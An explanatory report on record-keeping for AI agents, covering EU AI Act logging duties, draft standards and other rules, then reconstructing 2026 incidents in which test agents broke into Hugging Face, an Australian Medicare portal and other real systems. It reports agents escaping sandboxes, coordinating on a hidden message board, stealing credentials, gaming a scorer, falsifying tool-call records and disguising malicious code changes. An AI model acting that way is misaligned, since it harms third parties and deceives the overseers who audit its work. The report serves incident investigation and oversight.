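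Nian and colleagues looked for evidence in published code, using a report from Agent Audit, a program that some of them helped to build. Agent Audit reads source code and configuration files without running them. It scanned six open-source projects (OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct) and reported 617 security problems, 269 of which it rated critical. In 64 per cent of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model, which could let an attacker run commands or extract data.

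These figures count security flaws and measure logging only indirectly. Nian and colleagues argue that security is a prerequisite for auditability, because a tool with unchecked input can't produce a trustworthy record of its actions. They present the scan as a lower bound on the problem. The connection seems looser than they suggest, since a project could store every argument it passes to its tools without checking the input, and one with no security flaws could keep no records. The program placed only 134 findings in its highest confidence tier, and several of the six projects are research code that few companies would deploy. The scan raises concerns about the projects' security, but it doesn't measure what share of their actions an auditor could reconstruct.

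Surveys by companies that sell logging or security products are even weaker evidence. The seller chooses the questions and benefits from alarming answers, and a manager who responds may not know what the company's agents record. A useful study would sample deployments, ask each operator for the record of one past action, and count the fields in it.

### The EU's duty to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct legal duty to log what an AI system does. The duty applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, migration, biometrics and access to essential services. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk. One that refunds shop orders normally would not, so the Act would not require the shop to keep any record of order 8841.

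The Act uses "provider" for the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. This company is often not the model provider. A recruitment firm that builds a screening agent on another company's model and uses it under its own name could be both provider and deployer.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German engineering association VDE, these logs should help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, let the provider follow its performance after sale, and let deployers monitor its operation. The Act lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, so there is no such list for a screening agent. Logs from remote identification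 systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

As adopted in 2024, Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep automatically generated logs for a period suited to the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other laws, especially data protection law, set a different one. The duty covers only logs under the company's own control, so the recruitment firm would have to keep its own runtime's log but not the model provider's copy, which may be deleted within a month.

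These duties are not yet in force for high-risk systems. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, both say the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the screening agent, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The omnibus also clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market, so some older agents may stay outside the rules for longer.

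A company can keep a log without giving an injured person access to it. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, courts can order a defendant to disclose technical documents and logs, according to Agent Liability EU, a website of legal briefings. A court can also presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, which gives companies a reason to keep good records. But the directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a customer who was only owed 240 dollars couldn't rely on it.

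### Two unfinished standards

Article 12 leaves the technical detail to standards, and two are in preparation. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, links logging to the AI Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international and European bodies divide the work this way to avoid developing the same rules twice. If the EU cites the European standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act.

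Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, had reached its final draft, and an undated listing gives the same status. The European standard had only begun its round of comments. Its publication is planned for 30 May 2027, which would leave companies about six months before the first deadline.

The earlier draft by ISO/IEC (2025) makes risk the main basis for choosing which events to log. The system's documentation has to justify that choice, state how accurate the timestamps are, and explain what happens when the log runs out of memory. VDE's summary of the draft lists the error details to record, including failed operations, retries, fallbacks, escalations and recovery steps. Agent traces often omit retries and fallbacks, so a company that relies on its tracing tool's default settings may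 need to add logging for them.

The European draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not occur, so a missing reply from a payment company could qualify. Under its narrower definition of traceability, the logs should allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system was working like the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A log could meet that test without settling a dispute about one payment.

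The draft also defines harm as damage to health or interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these. If an agent pays a customer 240 dollars twice, the shop loses money, but this probably isn't harm in that sense. A company that used this definition to choose which events to log might record everything about a rejected job applicant and very little about a duplicate payment.

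The draft is stricter than the Act's six-month retention rule when a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm. The provider then has to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Suppose a screening agent wrongly rejects an applicant in January, and she learns in September that other applicants had the same experience. A log kept for six months would be gone. If the provider had classed the harm as irreversible, the draft would have required it to consider in advance how long such a pattern takes to emerge.

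### Payment cards, health records and government systems

Older rules about computer records also apply to agents, because they cover any software that handles the protected data. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard is a set of contractual rules for companies that handle card data. Each log entry must record the user, the type of event, the time, the origin, the affected data or system, and whether the event succeeded. Companies must keep these logs for 12 months, with the latest three months available for immediate analysis. If the shop's agent sends the payment company only an order number and never handles card data, its runtime may fall outside the standard.

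The security rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic health information. They therefore need some record of what an agent does when it reads patient files, but the rule doesn't list which fields the record must contain, so each organization has to decide how much detail is enough.

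The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, that federal agencies have to apply. One control requires audit records to include the type, time, place, source and outcome of an event, and the identity of those involved. In its explanation of the control, NIST describes an outcome as success or failure and any results specific to the event. This is the clearest requirement to record outcomes among the rules discussed here, though NIST didn't write it specifically for AI agents.

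In 2024, Australia's cyber security agency published *Best Practices for Event Logging and Threat Detection* with its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Singapore and other countries. The agencies recommend storing logs centrally, protecting them from changes, using consistent timestamps and, where possible, including a unique identifier for matching events. They also warn that a company can take up to 18 months to discover an intrusion, which is three times the AI Act's minimum retention period for logs. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, calls for continued monitoring of agents after deployment. Both documents are non-binding guidance.

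### What the rules require and what they leave out

The rules can be compared by the kinds of record they cover and by whether they require the outcome.

| Rule | Records it mainly covers | Outcome | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Execution records | No explicit requirement | Six months |
| ISO/IEC 24970, 2025 draft | Execution records, including errors and human intervention | The outcome of a user's request can trigger an entry | Depends on risk and other laws |
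| Payment card standard | Access records | Success or failure of the event | 12 months |
| HIPAA security rule | Access and activity records | No explicit requirement | None stated for logs |
| NIST's security controls | Access and execution records, depending on the events chosen | Required for each event | Set by the organisation |

No rule in the table requires a company to obtain logs from its model provider or from the outside services its agent calls. Those companies may have their own record-keeping duties, as payment companies do for their accounts, but the law doesn't require anyone to join the separate records, so an investigator would still have to ask each company and match the answers. ISO/IEC's draft does require traceability between several events, but only where it is needed for risk management and technically feasible.

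The requirements on outcomes are also weaker than they first appear. ISO/IEC's draft lists "user request outcome" as a trigger for a log entry. A company could probably satisfy this by storing the reply its agent received, because the draft covers the operation, inputs, outputs and context of the AI system itself. For the second refund of order 8841, that reply was "succeeded". NIST's control has the same weakness when the recording system doesn't have the actual result. The shop's runtime could accurately log the first refund call as a failure even though the refund itself went through.

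A rule would need an extra step to address this. For payments, deletions and other consequential actions, it could require the deployer to check the affected system and record the result with its source, or record "unknown" until it has a result. None of the rules in the table requires this.

Current products are harder to compare with the rules, because the Index describes what people can see, while the rules concern what companies store. The twelve agents without usage monitoring aren't necessarily breaking the rules. Most are general-purpose products that become part of a high-risk system only when somebody uses them for something like hiring. But a deployer planning such a use would have to find out before buying whether it can export a log and keep it for six months. For many of the business platforms in the Index, the public documents don't show whether this is possible.

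### The case against recording everything

Storing every transcript in full to make up for missing fields would put the privacy of the people whose words are in it at risk. A customer who asks for a refund may explain that she was in hospital when the parcel arrived. A tool result may contain her address, her other orders or a password that somebody pasted into a note. Anyone who breaks into the log gets all of this information, though the shop needs very little of it to audit the refund.

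Employees have another reason to object, because a record that links each request to the person who made it also shows how fast they work, how often they correct themselves and when they take breaks. A manager could use an audit log to rank staff, even though that wasn't its purpose. Employees who expect this may stop giving the agent useful context or do awkward tasks outside the system, which would make the record less complete.

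Logging also adds complexity, can slow a system down and increases the resources it uses, as ISO/IEC's draft acknowledges. Some of the extra storage and processing comes from poor design. Suppose a run has 20 model calls and each step adds 10 kilobytes to the conversation. A runtime that stores the complete input every time keeps 10 + 20 + ... + 200 = 2,100 kilobytes. One that stores each new piece once, with a list of the pieces sent in each call, needs little more than 200 kilobytes. At 10,000 runs a day, the totals are about 21 gigabytes and 2 gigabytes. The staff time needed to protect the log, answer requests for access and investigate alerts is harder to reduce.

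These objections are strong against keeping full transcripts indefinitely, but much weaker against keeping only the fields that a specific rule needs. To check the shop's rule on refunds above 200 dollars, an auditor needs the amounts, times and approvals, but doesn't need to know about the customer's stay in hospital. Four measures can preserve most of the evidence with less exposure.

The simplest method is to redact individual fields. The runtime stores the order number and the amount but removes the message text, or removes only passwords and card numbers. ISO/IEC's draft treats redaction and filtering as possible functions of the logging component. But somebody has to decide before an incident which details will matter. If the customer's email contained a hidden instruction to the agent, investigators can't find it in a log without the text. Automatic filters also miss secrets in unexpected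 formats.

A company can also store a hash instead of the content. If a customer still has the email she sent, an auditor can hash her copy and confirm that it is the one the agent received. The email can't be recovered from the hash if nobody kept a copy. Outsiders could still recover short values, such as phone numbers, by guessing, so the company can add a long random value to the data before hashing and keep that value secret.

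Under split custody, no single person can open the full record. The shop could encrypt its transcripts so that decryption needs one key from the security team and another from an employee representative or an outside lawyer. Each opening would also be logged. This makes casual surveillance difficult, but it slows investigation when an agent is still causing damage. The shop would need an emergency procedure, which people may come to use for ordinary requests.

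With tiered retention, finally, the company keeps sensitive content for a short time and a small set of fields for longer. The shop might adopt this arrangement:

| Part of the record | Who can read it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Employee code, agent, order, amount, approval, times and the payment company's refund number | Auditors and finance staff | Two years |
| Hashes of messages and tool results | Auditors | Two years |
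| Encrypted transcript | Two key holders together | 90 days, or until a dispute ends |

If the customer complained after six weeks, the shop could still open the transcript. After five months, it could show that the manager approved one refund of 240 dollars and that the payment company made two, but not what the employee had typed. Keeping transcripts for only 90 days seems reasonable for refunds. It might not be lawful for a high-risk system, because the company must keep any automatically generated log under its control for at least six months, unless data protection law requires earlier deletion.

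The objection about surveillance is the hardest to answer, because an audit needs to know which employee was involved. The shop can log a code such as employee-17 and give the list of names to someone outside the chain of management, who reveals a name only when there is a dispute. In a shop with two employees, everyone will be able to tell from the working hours who employee-17 is. A shop that small has to protect its employees through an agreement about what managers may use the log for and a record of who has opened it.

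## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion in three sets of records

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and intended each to work alone, without internet access. But some of them found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

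Nobody had asked for the intrusion, so investigators had to work backwards from what each party had stored instead of following a person's request to its outcome. Hugging Face had evidence of what the intruders did, and OpenAI had its agents' transcripts and its own security alerts. Outside researchers later read the transcripts together with the messages the agents had exchanged.

### What Hugging Face reconstructed

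Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, three days after the company shut the agents out. A language model that sorts security signals had helped flag the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, build a timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days.

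Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model the system used. It considered a jailbroken hosted model and an unrestricted open-weight model. Neither was right, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model inside OpenAI.

A longer technical timeline followed on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's count of about 17,600 actions, which Hugging Face sorted into about 6,280 clusters. The company reconstructed the actions from logs that the agent had left on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. This sandbox was probably the one that OpenAI later described as the agents' launchpad, which belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal.

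The outside log covered more than Hugging Face's own servers could have recorded. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the timeline contains 3,779 actions on 9 July and 1,135 on 10 July. Together these are 28 per cent of the total, and all came before the agents extracted any data from Hugging Face's servers. The daily count peaked at 7,677 on 11 July.

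Hugging Face was lucky to have this log, because the agents had full control of the sandbox and could have deleted or changed what they left there. The figure of 17,600 covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover, and the company could not calculate what share of the total they were.

### OpenAI's alerts

OpenAI had more information about the agents than anyone else, and its staff received some of it before the intrusion. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes three alerts.

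| Date | What staff found after the alert | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run were probing the network and using an internal system as a message board | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run |
| 5 July | Someone had gained administrator access to the same system | Took the system offline and replaced it; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
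| 19 July | Agents in an ExploitGym run were behaving unexpectedly | Began the investigation that led to Hugging Face |

The internal system was Artifactory, which supplied the agents with software packages. The staff who investigated the June alert correctly identified the evaluation and the message board. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the board or why it mattered. OpenAI acknowledges that some signals could have led to an earlier response. More detailed logging would not have fixed this, because the staff had the relevant facts and didn't act on them.

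OpenAI now runs monitors that read models' reasoning and alert security staff. It says the current system would have caught the activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible but hard to assess without knowing how often the monitors raise false alarms. Staff who receive many harmless alerts may dismiss a serious one, and in June OpenAI's staff decided to let the run continue.

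Individual agents were also hard to identify from Artifactory's access records, because many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads after the July outage, but agents on the message board still identified themselves only by names they had chosen.

On 13 July, one agent reported that it had accidentally posted as another. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of the day 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. Nothing tied a signing key to a particular run, so investigators still had to find a message in a transcript to identify the run that sent it.

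### How the companies matched their evidence

For a week after the intrusion, OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the explanation without knowing it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the date of this contact as 16 July. When the 19 July alert arrived, OpenAI had no indication that it was related to Hugging Face's incident.

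OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff were examining files from an account on an outside storage service that the report calls Organization 1. The agents had used this account to store data and tools. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It also said that its investigation had turned up the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

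The two companies' records had no shared correlation identifier, but three other values happened to link them. Matching user credentials were weak evidence, because the agents had found them in a public dataset, where any other attacker could have found them too. The name of OpenAI's internal server was strong evidence, because few outsiders would have had any reason to use it. The shared storage account was also strong evidence, because both companies had found it independently.

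Hugging Face may have had an earlier clue on 10 July, when it rejected some of the agents' requests as bot traffic because they came from an OpenAI server. But OpenAI was a customer, so traffic from its servers would not have been suspicious in itself.

### What the outside researchers received

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two employees of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and one of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them the models' full reasoning, which its customers can't read, and a copy of the message board, which had about 1.2 million entries. The agents had split large files into many entries, so the entries made up just over 70,000 separate messages and files.

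The researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and depended on the company to select the transcripts. The selection changed a great deal over the three visits.

| Visit | Transcripts | What the researchers could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Too little was certain for confident conclusions |
| 5 and 6 August | About 285 | The set contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack |
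| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | The set was nearly complete |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, a method that can miss steps investigators don't yet know about. During the second visit, the researchers searched the transcripts for the agents that had written 15 of the board's messages about Hugging Face. They found only three, though a more detailed search by OpenAI later found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

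For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's address. There were 1,196 of these, some of them already in the earlier set. In the combined set, the researchers counted about 1,200 agents that had used the board and about 700 that had taken part in the attack.

### Testing whether the transcripts were complete

METR tested the final set by picking 100 random messages from the board, excluding file fragments, and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The result depends on whether the aim is to find the agent that wrote a message or the specific action that wrote it.

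| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

The researchers concluded that agents in the set produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 per cent of it. Most transcripts had small gaps. When an agent's working environment was reset, its recent steps were lost from both the transcript and the agent's memory. One agent noticed messages on the board that it had written but did not remember sending. Other transcripts ended before the agent stopped posting.

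With a sample of 100, the true share of agents found could be slightly below 95 per cent, given that 99 were found, and the true share of actions could plausibly be between 86 and 97 per cent, given that 93 were found. A separate calculation suggested that resets had removed 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity after they found the board, which fits the result.

A more important limit is that the test starts from the board, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting there could not appear in the sample. The search rule for the final set would also have missed such an agent if it never mentioned the board. The agents also communicated in other places, including outside services. Based on scans of the transcripts, the researchers believe this communication was a small share of the total.

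Even so, this is much better evidence than a company's assurance that it has handed over everything. The agents wrote the board messages, while OpenAI's systems recorded the transcripts, so if a transcript is missing, some messages will have no known author. Hugging Face had no second record of this kind to check its record of 17,600 actions against.

### Rebuilding the missing times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't restore the missing timestamps in the time available. The researchers therefore looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for example by asking the computer for the date or receiving a dated reply from a website. They estimated the times of the actions between these moments by counting steps. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 40 and 10:30 at step 100, its action at step 60 would get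 the time 10:10.

To check the method, METR hid known times and estimated them from the others. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes. These tests overstate the method's accuracy because known times tend to occur close together. Where known times were sparse, or near the start or end of a transcript, an estimate could be hours off, and the largest error in the tests was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and METR's estimates were within a few minutes of them.

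The rebuilt times also agree well with the ones in OpenAI's report.

| Event | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An agent finds Hugging Face credentials, 10 July | About 09:40 | 09:41 |
| Agents first read data from a Hugging Face server, 11 July | About 04:40 | 04:38 |
| Agents first run a command on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | About 16:00 | 16:07 |

The agreement is not fully independent, since the researchers relied on both companies' timelines for some technical details. But the times are accurate enough to establish the order of the main events. They are less reliable for deciding which of two agents made a discovery first, because the gap between the two discoveries may be smaller than the error in the times.

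### AI analysts and their mistakes

Nobody could have read the transcripts in six days. Many contained several million tokens. Even one million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 50 hours to read. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

The researchers used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in free credits. These agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deleting messages or deceiving people, and rated the examples they found. Other agents then read the most important examples and wrote reports totalling well over a thousand pages.

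METR describes several errors. One analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change with a harmless description. The analyst's summary did not make the deception clear. A second analyst then suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

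There was also a possible conflict of interest, because the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol in the investigation and the same model had run about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. They did not catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. A model from another company could have repeated some of the searches, though it would have needed access to OpenAI's confidential transcripts.

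The researchers think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they also say a comparable investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI. Both claims seem right, and they suggest treating any count produced by an AI analyst as an estimate, including the figure of about 700 attackers. A quoted passage is strong evidence of what an agent wrote if a researcher has checked it against the transcript.

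Safety filters obstructed both investigations. Hosted models refused to help Hugging Face because its log was full of real attack commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider. OpenAI's researchers ran into similar filters until OpenAI turned them off. An organisation that expects to analyse an attack with AI should test the model on real attack logs in advance.

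### Falsified entries in the transcripts

At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, contained tool calls that the agents had falsified. The agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, so they had a reason to make the record misleading. Unlike the false entries in the experiment by Dai and colleagues, these were made during an actual incident, and nobody had asked for them.

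The cases METR found were small tests and easy to recognise. The agents often discussed them openly in their reasoning, which they do not seem to have tried to falsify. The researchers looked for larger or subtler cases and found none, but they can't rule them out because a successful falsification would be hard to detect. An earlier search for deception had missed even the obvious cases, which were found only on the third visit.

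The researchers found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had given them, but OpenAI's report states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log. Otherwise, at least one of the statements is wrong or incomplete.

The falsified entries probably don't change the main account of the intrusion, since other records support it. Hugging Face found the effects on its own systems, and hundreds of agents on the board discussed the attack. The falsified entries matter more for any claim that relies on a single tool result in one transcript.

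### Three accounts of the motive

Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their test. Schneier quotes it as believing that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation. OpenAI gives a similar explanation. METR agrees that the agents were trying to cheat, but concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

These motives are hard to distinguish from Hugging Face's evidence, because a download of a private file about the test looks the same whether the agent wants the answers or clues about the scoring. The transcripts are more informative because they include the agents' reasoning. An AI analyst examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment and found that 97 had expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' runs, so at least 86 had expressed both. The analyst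 judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 per cent and solutions or other runs for about 30 per cent.

These figures are weak evidence on their own, because the researchers had no time to check the classifications in detail and found the two motives hard to separate. Models' stated reasons can also be incomplete. But two other facts support the researchers' conclusion. The agents had already worked out the secret text that would count as proof of success, so they didn't need to steal it. They didn't submit it because they expected the scorer to reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, though OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

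OpenAI's figures also support this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and this 22 per cent accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Some of these tasks were probably impossible, and an agent that believed its task had no solution would have had a strong reason to look for a way to mislead the scorer rather than search for a solution.

### What each party could answer, and what nobody could

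The three sets of records were useful for different questions.

| Question | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do on Hugging Face's systems? | Rebuilt about 17,600 actions, with unknown gaps | Had the agents' commands and the replies they received | Relied partly on the companies' timelines |
| Whose agents were they? | Did not know before 20 July | Did not connect its agents with the intrusion before 20 July | Knew from the start |
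| How many took part? | Found a swarm of short-lived sandboxes | Had the transcripts needed for a count | Estimated about 700 |
| Did they alter public models or software? | Checked and found no evidence of it | Could not check this alone | Did not investigate |

Hugging Face could examine its own systems without help, but it could not have identified the agents' reasons with confidence. OpenAI's transcripts contained those reasons, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face to confirm that the two incidents were the same. The outside researchers had the best evidence of how the agents worked together, though their evidence of the damage was the least direct.

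Some discrepancies remain even where the records overlap. METR reports that the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials on 10 July had two that worked, while OpenAI reports 14, though both figures come from OpenAI's data. It is also unclear why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. The researchers suspect that something outside the agents ended their runs. Hugging Face's count of actions fell by about half that day, but its log could not have shown why.

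The copy of the message board may also be incomplete or altered. OpenAI made it on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the board, so they could have changed or deleted messages first. The researchers think this is unlikely, because they found only failed attempts in the transcripts and the agents had little reason to do it. But they had no transcripts from after 13 July to check for later attempts.

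OpenAI also set the limits of the outside investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of the company's response, and whether similar incidents had happened before. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, but the researchers say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

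The researchers also could not rerun an agent without a particular message to test whether that message had made it join the attack, because they never had access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident.

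## Other incidents investigated from agent records

The Hugging Face intrusion led OpenAI and Anthropic to search their old transcripts, and each found break-ins that nobody had noticed. In the same weeks, a network alert led the UK's AI Security Institute to discover agents acting against real people during a test. In two incidents from 2025, the agent made false statements that became part of the evidence.

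### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, as part of its internal training and testing, OpenAI gave an experimental model research questions to answer from published statistics. While working on a question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions, the model gained access to non-public files on a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, was not told for 83 days.

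Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. It dates the access to 19 June, Australian time, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
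| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness exists | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past runs. It could do so only because it still had records from June. If the agent had belonged to an ordinary API customer, OpenAI would normally have removed the agent's prompts and responses from its abuse-monitoring logs by mid-July.

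OpenAI knew for about the last third of the 83 days. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling the affected parties, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He also said that it should have told them much sooner.

Even with the extra time, OpenAI gave differing accounts of whether the model accessed credentials. Its email of 10 September said that its review had found no evidence of this. Its longer account of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), says that the model retrieved credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics, as quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI may have found more evidence by then, or it may have used the word "credentials" differently.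 Both accounts say that the review found no access to patients' records.

The portal's own records played no part in the discovery. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "blocks" had clearly been refusing the agent. A log of those refusals would have been an early warning if the portal kept one and somebody read it. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese said that the government's investigation would also examine why its systems had failed to detect the breach.

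When the agency's staff did investigate, they first confirmed that the portal had the weakness. This made OpenAI's account credible, but it did not show that anyone had used the weakness. To confirm the events of 19 June, they needed either OpenAI's records or traces on the server, such as the small test file that OpenAI said the model had created there.

OpenAI's agents had also used three other Australian government websites. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles at first said these interactions appeared "entirely normal". One of the sites was a reporting system for health data in the state of Victoria. OpenAI later said it was unclear to what extent the information there should have been accessible, and that this depended on the agency's access policies. A transcript can show what an agent received, but investigators need the data's owner to tell them whether outsiders were allowed to have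 it.

### Unread transcripts and a network alert

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Within a day, staff had found six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

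The transcripts had therefore contained the evidence for up to 16 weeks. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular, which supplied the test environments, could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The search took Anthropic's staff a day once they knew what to look for.

In each transcript, the test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anyone who read a transcript and believed the instructions would have taken the real companies in it for fictional ones, as Claude mostly did. The transcripts accurately recorded what people had told the model, but an investigator also needed to know how the network was set up.

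Anthropic tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. In the most serious incident, the agent obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, software that the agent had published ran on 15 outside systems.

It is harder to establish what the models believed. In the run that affected those 15 systems, Claude wrote early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation and never returned to the question. An auditor who quoted only one of these passages could present the run as either a knowing attack or an honest mistake, depending on the passage. In four other runs, the model recognised that its target was real and carried on.

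Anthropic concludes that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The false instructions support this conclusion regardless of the model's stated reasoning. The four runs in which the model continued count against it. Anthropic says the model assumed in those runs that the real system was part of the exercise, but this explanation relies on the model's reasoning text, which is weak evidence of why a model acted.

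The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, discovered an agent's unsanctioned behaviour three days after it started. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the behaviour started on 25 July, and on 28 July security staff received an alert about unusual data leaving a test system. The testers began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

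The network monitor was a general security tool that AISI had not designed for watching tests. Its alert didn't show what the agent had done or why, but it led staff to open the transcripts. AISI then searched all 122 runs, using automatic scans and human experts, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

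That leaves nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, or 3 per cent. These percentages don't measure how likely each model is to misbehave. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. That agent also left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used, so the runs influenced one another. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve its task within the permitted scope, though agents in other runs misbehaved with correct instructions.

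GitHub held another record of these events, but the agent tampered with part of it. When someone publicly questioned its proposed change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which could have misled later visitors to the page. AISI and GitHub later removed what the agent had left behind. This protects other users but makes outsiders more dependent on copies that AISI and GitHub hold.

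AISI could not determine when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and calls the evidence so far mixed. In its technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, AISI says that no real-world harm resulted "to the best of our knowledge".

### When the agent's claims were wrong

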